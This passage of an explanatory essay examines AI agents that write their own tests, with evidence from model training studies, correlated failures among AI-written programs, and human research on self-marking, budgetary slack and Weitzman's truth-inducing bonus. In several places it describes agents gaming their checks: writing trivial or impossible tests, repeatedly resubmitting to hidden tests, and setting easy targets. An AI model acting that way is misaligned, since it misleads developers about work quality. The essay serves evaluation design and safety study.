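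After both models had trained, the coder solved 15.3% of unseen problems. The same model solved 15.9% when it trained on the problems' original tests, which come from programming contests, and less than 12% when it trained on tests written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. This is better evidence than *Code-A1*'s that a trained tester's tests can work nearly as well as good existing ones.

The GPT-4o result also shows that using another developer's model to write the tests isn't enough. The coder learned more from the tests written by UTRL's tester, even though that tester began as a copy of the coder. But the comparison doesn't show the effect of authorship alone, because UTRL's tester had been trained to write tests and its invalid tests never affected the coder's reward.

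The gains from training the two models against each other soon shrank. After its first round of training, the tester caught 62.6% of the coder's programs. After the coder trained against those tests, the tester caught only 37.5%, and more training raised this to 44.7%. A third round brought no notable improvement.

*ATGen* (2025) separates the roles further by training an Alibaba model as the tester, using faulty programs written by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. It too checks the tester's expected outputs against a reference solution, and it uses human-written tests to confirm that the programs are faulty.

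### Independent programmers who made the same mistakes

A test written by someone else catches a bug only if that person gets right what the programmer got wrong. Suppose a program gives the wrong answer on 5% of inputs, and the test writer is also wrong on 5%. If these mistakes are independent, the test writer is right on 95% of the inputs where the program fails, so the tests can expose almost all of its errors. If both sets of mistakes come from the same misreading, the tests expose none of them.

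In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Engineers have long hoped that the teams' mistakes would be independent. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether they are in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, without discussing it with one another. Every program had to pass 200 tests, and the researchers then ran it on a million random inputs.

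In Knight and Leveson's experiment on N-version programming, the individual programs were very reliable, but two or more failed on the same input far more often than if their failures had been independent. Some advocates of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson published a reply accusing them of inaccurate statements.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents. They used the original specification and 69 combinations of five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. If these programs had failed independently, there would have been about 115 inputs on which at least two of them failed, but there were 429.

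Many of the shared failures came from the same geometry mistake. The specification requires the program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points lie almost in a straight line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains them. A test writer who made the same mistake would approve the faulty programs and reject the correct ones.

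Using a different tool helped only a little. When two programs both had failures, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same tool and 55% of pairs from different tools. The programmers in 1986 also made many of their shared mistakes in particular geometric calculations. This suggests that some of the same things are hard for both human and machine authors, although nobody compared their failures input by input.

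Combining programs can reduce failures even when their mistakes aren't fully independent. Taking the majority answer of three programs cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. Much of the original average came from one program that failed 10,469 times, and two better programs could outvote it. But the worst groups of three still failed 419 times, presumably because at least two of their programs made the same mistake.

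### How different are models from different developers?

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied this on a larger scale in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models write solutions to 224 contest problems in five programming languages, then measured how much a majority vote among five programs improved reliability. With programs from different models, the improvement was 44% of what it would be if failures were independent, compared with 24% for programs from one model.

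Varying the instructions hardly helped. The share was 42% when all five programs came from the same style of prompt and 44% when the styles varied. Telling the same model to "act as a sceptical tester" therefore probably won't make its tests much more independent, although the researchers varied prompts for writing code, not tests.

Failures overlapped even more on boundary cases, such as the largest permitted input, where an independent test would be most valuable. On these cases, 72% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than chance predicts, compared with 66% on ordinary inputs.

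The overlap extends beyond code. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to four-option multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had guessed among the wrong options. Pairs from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Accuracy was more strongly linked to agreement, which rose by more than 5 points with a one-standard-deviation increase in a model's accuracy.

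More capable models may therefore make fewer mistakes but have more of them in common. On this evidence, having another company's model write the tests adds only a little protection, and that protection could shrink as models improve. Some of the agreement probably comes from tempting wrong options, which may have no equivalent in programming.

A majority vote among models can't fix errors that most of them share. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of fifteen models answered correctly. Their majority answer was right on 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models were wrong about a question, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

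### Freezing some tests and hiding others

A developer can also finalize the criteria before the agent starts work. The agent then can't fit them to what it has produced or drop a requirement that proves difficult. *ExecCritic*, the bug-repair system from the first section, freezes its tests this way.

Freezing tests doesn't improve trivial ones. Frozen tests also can't target a particular program's weaknesses, the ability that made *Code-A1*'s tester more useful. A developer could get both benefits by keeping the frozen tests as minimum requirements and letting a separate tester add more once the code exists. The added tests would still need checking against a reference solution or by a person.

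Hidden tests stop an agent from writing code that passes only the tests it can see, but they become less useful each time the agent learns the result. If a wrong program has a 5% chance of passing the hidden tests, an agent that submits fourteen different wrong programs has about a 51% chance that at least one passes (1 − 0.95¹⁴).

Learning that hidden tests had failed helped Cuadron and Gupta's agents repair their work, so withholding those results has a drawback. A developer can use one hidden test suite for feedback and keep another whose results never reach the agent or affect its training. *LLM-Based Test Generation* uses the term "independent evaluation" only for evidence from the second kind of suite.

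### Tests that reject correct work

A tester that earns reward when programs fail has an incentive to write tests that no correct program can pass, such as one requiring a sorting function to return [1, 2] for the input [3, 1, 3]. *Code-A1*'s formula would give a suite of such tests a difficulty score of 0.8 against the sorting function in the earlier example, the highest score possible there.

The reference solution prevents this in both *Code-A1* and UTRL. After training, *Code-A1*'s 7-billion-parameter tester gave the right expected output in only about 37% of its tests on a separate benchmark, so a developer without a reference solution could not safely train a coder on tests like these. *Code-A1* suggests using agreement among several programs instead, but then any mistake that most of the programs share would be treated as correct.

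Valid tests can also be too hard to be useful for training, because the coder learns nothing from a problem if all its programs fail every test. *Code-A1* made its tester predict the expected outputs itself, partly to discourage inputs this difficult.

Tests written by careful, disinterested people can reject correct work too. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that many of the tests it had audited in SWE-bench Verified rejected correct solutions, according to the research group Epoch AI's page on the benchmark. Developers of the software projects in the benchmark wrote those tests, and they had no reason to make an AI agent fail.

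One common cause is a test that enforces a choice the description left open. *LLM-Based Test Generation* gives the example of sorting records with equal values, such as two customers of the same age. If the description doesn't say which should come first, either order is correct, but a test may accept only one.

In the repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment, the specification is unclear about whether a program should compare an angle directly or use the angle on the other side. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, but the required rounding rule can make them disagree when the angle is very close to the limit. The researchers' reference program used one method, and some of Gemini's programs used the other and so were counted as wrong.

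If a test accepts only the reference solution's output, running it on that solution can't expose the fault, because the solution will pass. A developer would have to run the test on several correct programs that make different choices, as *LLM-Based Test Generation* recommends.

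## What happens when people set or mark their own targets?

Schools and employers let people set and mark their own targets long before AI developers let models write their own tests. When little depends on the result, people mark themselves with moderate accuracy and often set goals they can't quite reach. When a grade or a bonus depends on it, they tend to raise their marks and lower their targets, but usually by much less than self-interest would suggest. A carefully designed bonus can make an honest target the most profitable one, if somebody else measures the result.

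### Students marking their own work

Students have a fair idea of how good their work is. *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment* combined 67 studies with more than 68,500 participants. It found a correlation of 0.466 between people's ratings of their own language ability and their performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If ratings and performance both follow a bell curve, about 65% of the people who performed above average also rated themselves above average, compared with 50% if they had guessed.

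However, a correlation can't detect inflation. If every student gave themselves ten points more than the teacher did, the correlation would still be a perfect 1. Studies therefore also need to compare the average marks.

Strong students tend to mark their own work too low, and weak students too high. Some of this would happen even if students were neither vain nor modest, because a student who deserves 10 out of 100 has much more room to err upwards than downwards.

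Agreement between students and teachers also depends on how researchers measure it. Falchikov and Boud (1989), in *Student self-assessment in higher education*, pooled studies that compared students' marks for their own work with teachers' marks, and found closer agreement in the better-designed studies. Poorly designed studies may therefore have made students look less accurate than they are. In the language meta-analysis, agreement also varied with training and with whether people had criteria to apply.

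People also mark their own work more accurately when they know the subject. *How Accurate Are Our Students?* (León, Panadero and García-Martínez, 2023) reviewed the research on how well students score their own work. Browne's summary of the review quotes its finding that students who had mastered a topic were significantly more precise, though still not perfect. A student who has misunderstood fractions will make mistakes in a fractions test and then mark them as correct. Similarly, an agent that misreads a task and writes both the code and the test will write a test that accepts its mistake.

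Marking one's own work can also be a good way to learn. In *The Impact of Self- and Peer-Grading on Student Learning* (2006), Sadler and Good had students in four middle-school science classes mark tests. The students' marks agreed closely with their teacher's, although weaker students tended to give themselves higher marks than the teacher did. On a later retest, students who had marked their own tests had improved far more than those who had marked a classmate's. Students seem to gain more from assessing themselves when someone else also comments on their work.

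### When the mark counts towards the grade

In *Summative self-assessment in higher education*, Tejeiro, Gómez-Vallecillo and colleagues (2012) tested whether students still mark themselves accurately when the mark counts towards their final grade. They studied 122 first-year trainee teachers at the University of Cádiz, in two groups. Accuracy fell when the self-mark counted, even though it decided only 5% of the grade. A student who deserved 60 out of 100 and claimed 100 would have gained just two points on the final grade.

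The two groups took different courses, which may explain part of the difference in accuracy. But the result is what we would expect given the incentive, and Tejeiro and colleagues advise teachers to use self-marking only to help students learn. Many educators give the same advice, usually based on less data.

Self-marks may be inaccurate even when nothing depends on them, because a student with nothing to gain from a high mark may also have little reason to mark carefully. León and colleagues suggest telling students that accuracy matters while keeping the exercise purely for learning, but none of the studies in their review had done this.

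### Study goals that earn nothing

Setting a goal differs from marking a result because the goal comes first and can change how hard someone works. Clark, Gill and colleagues (2018), in *Using Goals to Motivate College Students*, ran two large experiments in an introductory economics course at an American public university. They asked about half the students, chosen at random, to set goals. In the first experiment, the goals were for grades or exam scores. In the second, they were for the number of online practice exams to complete, up to five, before each of the three real exams.

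The goals were private, and students earned nothing for meeting them. They got a little course credit for completing the survey where they were asked to set a goal, whatever goal they chose. The software later reminded them of their goal.

| | Goals for grades and scores | Goals for practice exams |
|---|---|---|
| Students in the experiment | 1,967 | 2,004 |
| Average goal | 89.5 out of 100 | 4.05 out of 5 |
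| Average result | 78.4 | 3.14 |
| Share of goals met | 24% | 53% |
| Effect of asking for goals | Small gain in course performance, possibly chance | About half a practice exam more over the course |

Unlike the agent that wrote the same trivial test ten times, these students aimed so high that they missed about half of their practice goals and three-quarters of their grade goals. They could have chosen goals they were almost sure to meet, such as completing one practice exam, which almost everyone in the group without goals did. If each goal met had earned a point, students could have collected points by aiming that low, but Clark and colleagues did not test whether they would.

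Asking students to set practice goals raised the number of practice exams they completed by about 6%, from an average of 8.6 out of 15. Their average course score was also 0.068 standard deviations higher, though this difference could be due to chance. The effect on women was close to zero, while men completed about 11% more practice exams and scored 0.159 standard deviations higher.

Clark and colleagues explain the results by arguing that people put off work whose benefits come later and dislike falling short of a target they have in mind. A goal of four practice exams makes stopping at three feel like a small loss, which counteracts the temptation to stop. Setting a goal for a grade works less well, because the grade comes months later and depends partly on luck. Students may also misjudge which kind of study would raise their grade, whereas with practice exams the teacher had already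 picked a useful task and the student chose only how much to do.

In the experiments, asking students to set grade goals had hardly any effect. Ambitious goals are still easy to overrate, because students who set higher grade goals got better results than those who set lower ones, with a correlation of 0.203 after allowing for differences in background. Most of that correlation probably arises because students who expect to do well also aim high.

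### Objectives that teachers write for themselves

Some American school districts have tied teachers' pay or job evaluations to goals the teachers set themselves. Denver began a trial in 1999 in which teachers wrote learning objectives for their students, a principal approved the objectives, and teachers who met them earned a bonus.

People who set their own targets have an incentive to set them low. A teacher who expects 70% of a class to reach a certain score is more likely to earn the bonus with a target of 50%. The principal can reject that target, but usually knows less about the class than the teacher. If nearly every teacher meets their targets, the teaching may have been good or the targets may have been easy. To tell the two apart, a district would need a test that the teachers did not choose.

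### Employees rating their own performance

Employees agree with their supervisors about their own work less than their colleagues do. In *A Meta-Analysis of Self-Supervisor, Self-Peer, and Peer-Supervisor Ratings* (1988), Harris and Schaubroeck found a correlation of 0.35 between self-ratings and supervisors' ratings, compared with 0.62 between colleagues' and supervisors' ratings. Employees also rated themselves higher on average. Supervisors see only part of the work, so the gap doesn't prove that the employees were wrong. But colleagues also see only part of it, and they still agreed more with supervisors.

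Paying people to reach a target seems to make them overstate what they have done. *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?* describes a laboratory experiment in which participants solved anagrams for seven rounds and reported their own scores. Some earned a bonus for reaching a target, some earned a fixed amount per word, and others competed for a prize. All three groups found about the same number of correct words, but the group paid for reaching a target claimed more unearned words than the other two.

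A bonus tied to a target is paid only when the target is reached. Suppose the target is nine words and someone finds eight. Claiming one extra word would earn the whole bonus, whereas under payment per word it would earn only the pay for that word. The experimenters had set the target, so the problem came only from self-marking. An employee who also set the target could choose eight and earn the bonus without lying.

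### Proposing an easy budget

Many companies ask employees to propose the targets that will later determine their pay. An employee usually knows better than a manager how much work is possible. Accountants call such a target a budget, even when it is a number of units to produce. They call the amount by which an employee understates what is possible *budgetary slack*. In a 1973 survey by Onsi, 80% of middle managers said they bargained for slack.

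*The Effects of Reputation and Ethics on Budgetary Slack* (Stevens, 2002) measured budgetary slack in an experiment with 52 accounting students. Each student translated numbers into letters for three minutes at a time, and six correct translations made one unit. Students proposed a budget before each of five rounds. Each round paid $1.35, plus 5 cents for every unit above the budget.

By the fifth round, students produced about 15 units. A student who set an honest budget of 15 would have earned $1.35, while one who set a budget of zero would have earned $2.10 for the same work. According to the instructions, the imaginary company wanted budgets equal to students' forecasts, but students could choose any level.

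On average, the students set their final budgets 41% below what they could be expected to produce. A student making 15 units would set a budget of about 9 and earn about $1.65, so the typical student took less than half of the available gain. But in every round and condition, some students claimed the maximum slack and others hardly any.

Earlier experiments found even less slack. Stevens reports that participants in a 1988 study by Waller set budgets averaging 80% of their estimated performance, although a budget of zero would have paid best. In a 1985 experiment by Young, participants' attitudes to risk affected how much slack they built in, which makes sense because a low budget also protects against a bad day. Participants also felt more pressure to be truthful when the manager would learn how much they could produce, and those who felt more pressure built in less slack.

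### A bonus that makes the honest target pay best

Managers of Soviet factories had the same incentive on a much larger scale. A factory that beat its quota earned a bonus, so its manager tried to convince planners that it could produce very little. The planners could not abolish targets and just pay for output, because they needed to know in advance how much each factory would deliver to the others. From 1971 they introduced a bonus that depended on how ambitious the target was as well as on meeting it. Weitzman (1976) worked out its properties in *The new Soviet incentive model*.

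The scheme has three steps. The planners announce a starting target, a bonus for meeting it, and three rates called *a*, *b* and *c*. The manager then chooses a final target, and the planned bonus rises by b for every unit above the starting target or falls by b for every unit below it. Once the output is known, the manager gets a for each unit above the final target, or loses c for each unit below it. If B is the starting bonus, s the starting target, t the final target and y the output, the manager receives

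B + b(t − s) + a(y − t) if output reaches the target

B + b(t − s) − c(t − y) if it falls short

The rates must satisfy a < b < c. In this example, a is 0.2, b is 0.3 and c is 0.5. The starting target is 80 units, the starting bonus is zero, and the factory will produce 100 units. The table compares this scheme with one that pays only 0.2 for each unit above the manager's target.

| Manager's target | Weitzman's scheme | Pay only for beating the target |
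|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4 | 4 |
| 90 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 2 |
| 100 | 6 | 0 |
| 110 | 9 − 5 = 4 | 0 |
| 120 | 12 − 10 = 2 | 0 |

With the ordinary bonus, the manager earns the most by proposing the lowest target the planners will accept, whereas with Weitzman's scheme, proposing the true output earns the most. While the target is below the true output, raising it by one unit earns b but reduces the surplus by one unit, which loses a, for a net gain of b − a, or 0.1. Once the target has reached the true output, raising it by one unit still earns b but creates a shortfall that costs c, for a net loss of c − b, or 0.2.

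The manager doesn't gain by holding back production either, at least within the year. Once the target is fixed, each extra unit adds 0.5 to the bonus while output is below the target and 0.2 once it is above.

### When the manager is unsure

A manager who can't predict output exactly has to weigh two risks. Let P be the probability that output reaches the target. Raising the target by one unit gains b − a with probability P and loses c − b with probability 1 − P. The best target is where these balance, which gives

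P = (c − b) / (c − a)

With the rates above, P is 0.2/0.3, or two-thirds. If output is equally likely to be anywhere from 85 to 115, the manager will choose 95, a little below the average of 100. The planners know the rates, so they can correct for this. They can also change the rates. If c is 0.4, P is one-half and the manager will choose 100.

Weitzman recommends that b reflect the value of a unit the planners were promised, that a reflect the value of an unexpected unit, and that c reflect the damage from an unexpected shortage. The rate c should be high for an engine part, because one missing part can stop an entire assembly line. If c were 1.1, the manager would choose a target they had an 89% chance of meeting. Weitzman found no evidence that Soviet planners had calculated the rates this way, though they did specify that a should be at least 30% below b, and c at least 30% above it.

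If the extra effort needed to make up a missing unit costs the manager less than the penalty c, the manager will work harder to avoid the shortfall. The cost of that effort then replaces c in the formula for the target. If the effort costs the equivalent of 0.4 per unit, the manager in the example will set a target of 100 and make up any shortage. The planners get a more ambitious and more reliable target.

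### What the bonus takes for granted

Under this scheme, the manager chooses how much output to promise but not what counts as a unit, and someone else must measure the output. An agent that promised to pass 100 tests of its own could do so by writing 100 easy ones. If the tests were hidden from the agent, a developer could in principle use the formula to reward its forecast of how many it will pass, much as other rewards encourage accurate reports.

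The model also uses a single measure of performance and holds inputs and the mix of products fixed. A shoe factory paid by the number of pairs might meet an honest target with shoes that fall apart. *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (Snowberger, 1977) extended the analysis to several objectives at once.

The formula holds only if managers care about their average bonus and not about how much it varies. Weitzman assumes that uncertainty is small enough for this to be reasonable. A manager who dislikes risk will set a lower target than the formula predicts, and planners who don't know how cautious the manager is can't tell exactly how much lower.

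The manager must have no control over the starting target either. Lowering it from 80 to 70 would add 3 to the bonus in the example, whatever final target the manager chose. Weitzman has the planners set the starting target from their own information, because asking the manager would bring back the problem the scheme was meant to solve.

The weakest assumption is that this year's results don't affect next year's terms. Planners often raise a target after a good year, a practice known as the *ratchet*. Suppose each year's starting target equals the previous year's output and the manager always sets an honest final target. A factory that goes from 80 to 100 units in the first year and stays there earns 6 that year and nothing afterwards. A factory that produces 80 units for four years and 100 in the fifth also earns 6. Since producing more takes effort, the manager does better by waiting. If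 the starting target stayed at 80 throughout, the first factory would earn 30 over the five years and the second would earn 6.

The Soviet reform was supposed to prevent this by fixing the terms for five years. Weitzman thought the longer delay would considerably reduce the problem but not remove it. Early press reports described factories that had trouble understanding the scheme and planners who were unsure how strictly to apply it. In lecture slides on the model, Grigoriadis concludes that the scheme did not work in practice because of the ratchet. The slides include no data to support this, but the arithmetic makes it plausible.

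In the experiments reported in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011), participants restricted their output substantially when they expected firms to respond to good performance by raising requirements or cutting pay. Competition in the labour market nearly eliminated this ratchet effect, whether conditions favoured the firms or the workers, but a Soviet factory could not switch to another planning ministry.

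### The bonus in the laboratory

The scheme works well within a single experiment, where no planner can make the terms stricter. *Determinants of Moral Judgments Regarding Budgetary Slack* (Hobson, Mellon and Stevens, 2011) reports on a second group of 52 students who did the same translation task as Stevens's first group. They earned 10 cents for each unit in the budget, gained 5 cents for each unit above it and lost 15 cents for each unit below it.

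Under these rates, someone who makes 15 units earns $1.50 with a budget of 15, $1.20 with a budget of 9 and $1.25 with a budget of 20. In the last round, slack averaged 3.6% of expected production, compared with 41.1% in the group paid only for beating the budget. The researchers randomly assigned students to the two schemes, so the gap in slack is strong evidence that the pay formula caused it.

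The formula matters most when the manager doesn't know what the employee can do. In an experiment by Chow, Cooper and Waller (1988), a similar scheme significantly reduced slack when the manager lacked this information, but slack under the two schemes did not differ significantly when the manager had it. According to Stevens, Waller found that switching to such a scheme significantly reduced slack only among risk-neutral participants, which fits Weitzman's assumption.

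These results come from students doing simple tasks for a few dollars. The translation task was also close to the ideal case for the formula, because it involved so little uncertainty that most students found it easy to predict their output. Hobson and colleagues point out that companies in market economies rarely use such schemes. *Empirical Budgeting Research in Accounting Journals* (Batt, 2025) reviewed 59 studies from two decades and found significant gaps between academic research on budgeting and the problems companies face.

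Weitzman suggested also using the formula outside central planning, in government contracts. When a government pays a contractor's costs, the contractor may misstate the likely cost at the start. The formula can use a cost estimate as the target instead of an output, and count lower costs as better performance. The contractor then earns the most by giving an honest estimate.

### Other ways to make a low target costly

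A company can also discourage low targets without a special bonus formula. *Using budgets for performance evaluation* reports an experiment in which the company used an employee's proposed budget both to allocate resources to the employee and to judge their performance. An employee who proposed a low target to make success easy would have received fewer resources. Slack disappeared, and effort and performance rose.

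When budgets did not affect resources, showing employees' budgets and performance to their co-workers reduced slack instead. Co-workers do the same job, so they may know better than a manager what is realistic.

Setting a minimum based on past performance can also reduce slack. Stevens describes a 1991 experiment by Chow and others in which this worked as well as a truth-inducing bonus. Over a longer period, however, it creates a ratchet effect. An employee who knows that this month's output will become next month's minimum has a reason to slow down now, which a short experiment may not reveal.

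### Conscience, reputation and commitment

Some of these findings depend on motives other than pay. Stevens tried to identify them by changing what the experimenter, who played the manager, could see. In one condition the manager saw each student's budget and previous output, in another only the budget, and in a third nothing. The manager could not reject a budget or change anyone's pay, so students had no financial reason to care what the manager saw.

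| What the manager saw | Average slack | Concern for the manager's opinion (1 to 7) | Belief that slack is unethical (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget and previous output | 36% | 4.47 | 4.94 |
| Budget only | 26% | 3.88 | 4.94 |
| Nothing | 60% | 2.83 | 4.56 |

Students cared less about the manager's opinion when the manager knew less, but their ethical views hardly changed. Stevens concludes that reputation limits slack only when someone might notice it, while ethics also limits it in private. Even the unobserved students left 40% of the possible slack unused. Slack was lowest in the middle condition, which doesn't fit the reputation theory neatly, and each condition had only 17 or 18 students.

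Students who objected more strongly to slack also built in less of it. They gave their views after the experiment, so some may have adjusted their principles to fit what they had done. But Hobson and colleagues found that the group with the most slack rated it more unethical (4.81 out of 7) than the group with the truth-inducing bonus did (3.83), which is hard to explain as self-justification. The researchers suggest that people see much more of a moral question when honesty costs them money than when it earns them money.

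The study goals in Clark and colleagues' work also depend on human psychology. A private goal with no reward can change behaviour only if falling short of it bothers the person who set it. The usual reinforcement learning reward has no equivalent of that discomfort, so a developer shouldn't expect a trained agent to work harder because it wrote itself an ambitious goal. A goal might still help by reminding the agent what to do next.

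Weitzman's result assumes only that whoever sets the target chooses the one with the highest average bonus. It doesn't depend on conscience or commitment. Training usually pushes a policy towards higher average reward, so in this respect a policy may fit the theory better than a cautious factory manager. The ratchet doesn't depend on human motives either, but it would affect a policy only if training credited actions with rewards from later periods, as ordinary reinforcement learning does within an episode.

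People's restraint about slack is the finding least likely to carry over to language models. A model may learn similar restraint from human writing and at first rarely write itself an easy test, but training on the reward can weaken that restraint. Practice weakened it even in people. When nobody could see their budgets, more of the students in Stevens's study chose the maximum slack as the five rounds went on.
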